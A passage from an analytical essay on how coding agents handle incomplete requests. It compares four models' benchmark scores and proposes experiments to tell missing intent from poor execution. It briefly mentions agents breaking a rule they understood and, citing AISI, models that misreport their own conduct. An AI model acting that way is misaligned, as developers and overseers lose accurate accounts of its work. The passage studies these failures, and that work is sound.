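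Asking better questions also helps only when the user has the answers. In TiGanEval, the user does not know about the missing requirements, so the agent has to find them in the project. Four models appear in both benchmarks, and their results may suggest whether models that are good at asking are also good at finding requirements themselves. The last column shows each model's success with the partial request divided by its success with full information.

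| Model | HiL-Bench: the user knows the answer | TiGanEval: partial request, first submission | TiGanEval: estimated chance of recovering the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.3% | 25.0% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56.3% | 10.9% | 14% |
| Kimi-K3 | 42.7% | 21.9% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 10.9% | 17% |

GLM-5.3-Flash did much better than Kimi-K3 when it could ask someone who knew the answer, but much worse when it had to investigate. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the best of the four models at both. This is weak evidence because there were only four models and the harnesses differed, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that gets better at asking will also get better at investigating.

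Better execution does not seem to automatically improve how models handle incomplete requests either. MiMo-v2.6-Flash had the highest success rate in TiGanEval with full information, at 82.8%, but lost 64 points when the request was incomplete. Kimi-K3 had a lower rate with full information, at 75.0%, and lost 53 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should train the next generation of models specifically to handle incomplete requests. However, they tested only one generation, so they have no trend to compare with the rapid improvement on HiL-Bench.

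No model can infer certain requirements, since about half of the later requirements in the SWE-chat sample had to come from the developer. A better model could notice an undecided question sooner and explain it more clearly, but the developer would still have to answer it.

### What would decide between these explanations

Whether intent or execution is the central difficulty depends on how many real failures would disappear if the agent knew what the developer wanted. To measure this, researchers could take a random sample of real requests, including ones that users later abandoned, and run each request twice, once with its original wording and once with an added list of requirements that the developer had confirmed. The list would give no hints about which code to change. The developer would then judge the results. The share of failures that the list removed would be due to intent, and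 most of the remainder would be due to execution.

People who see review as the bottleneck predict that checking code would take almost as long even if agents understood every request. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same patches, with or without a confirmed statement of what the developer wanted, assigned at random, and recording how long they took and how many faults they missed. If the statement made little difference, review would be a separate problem that better inference can't solve. If it greatly reduced both time and errors, much of the difficulty of review would come from not knowing what the developer wanted.

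To separate misunderstanding from non-compliance, researchers need to know what a model understood before it acted. They could pause a run just before a decisive step and ask a copy of it what the user wants and whether the step fits. The original run would continue without seeing the question, so it could not be influenced by it. If the copy answers correctly and the original breaks the rule anyway, the agent understood the rule but did not comply. If the copy answers incorrectly, the agent probably misunderstood, although AISI's results show that models do not always report their own conduct accurately.

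Testing the claim about progress requires running several generations of models in the same harness, with no special instructions to ask or investigate. The tasks should include requirements that the user can supply, requirements that only the project's records reveal, and choices that the user has not yet made. If newer models improve on all three, including by getting users to make their choices earlier, general progress may be enough. If they improve only when the user already knows the answer, model developers will have to train for the other cases directly.
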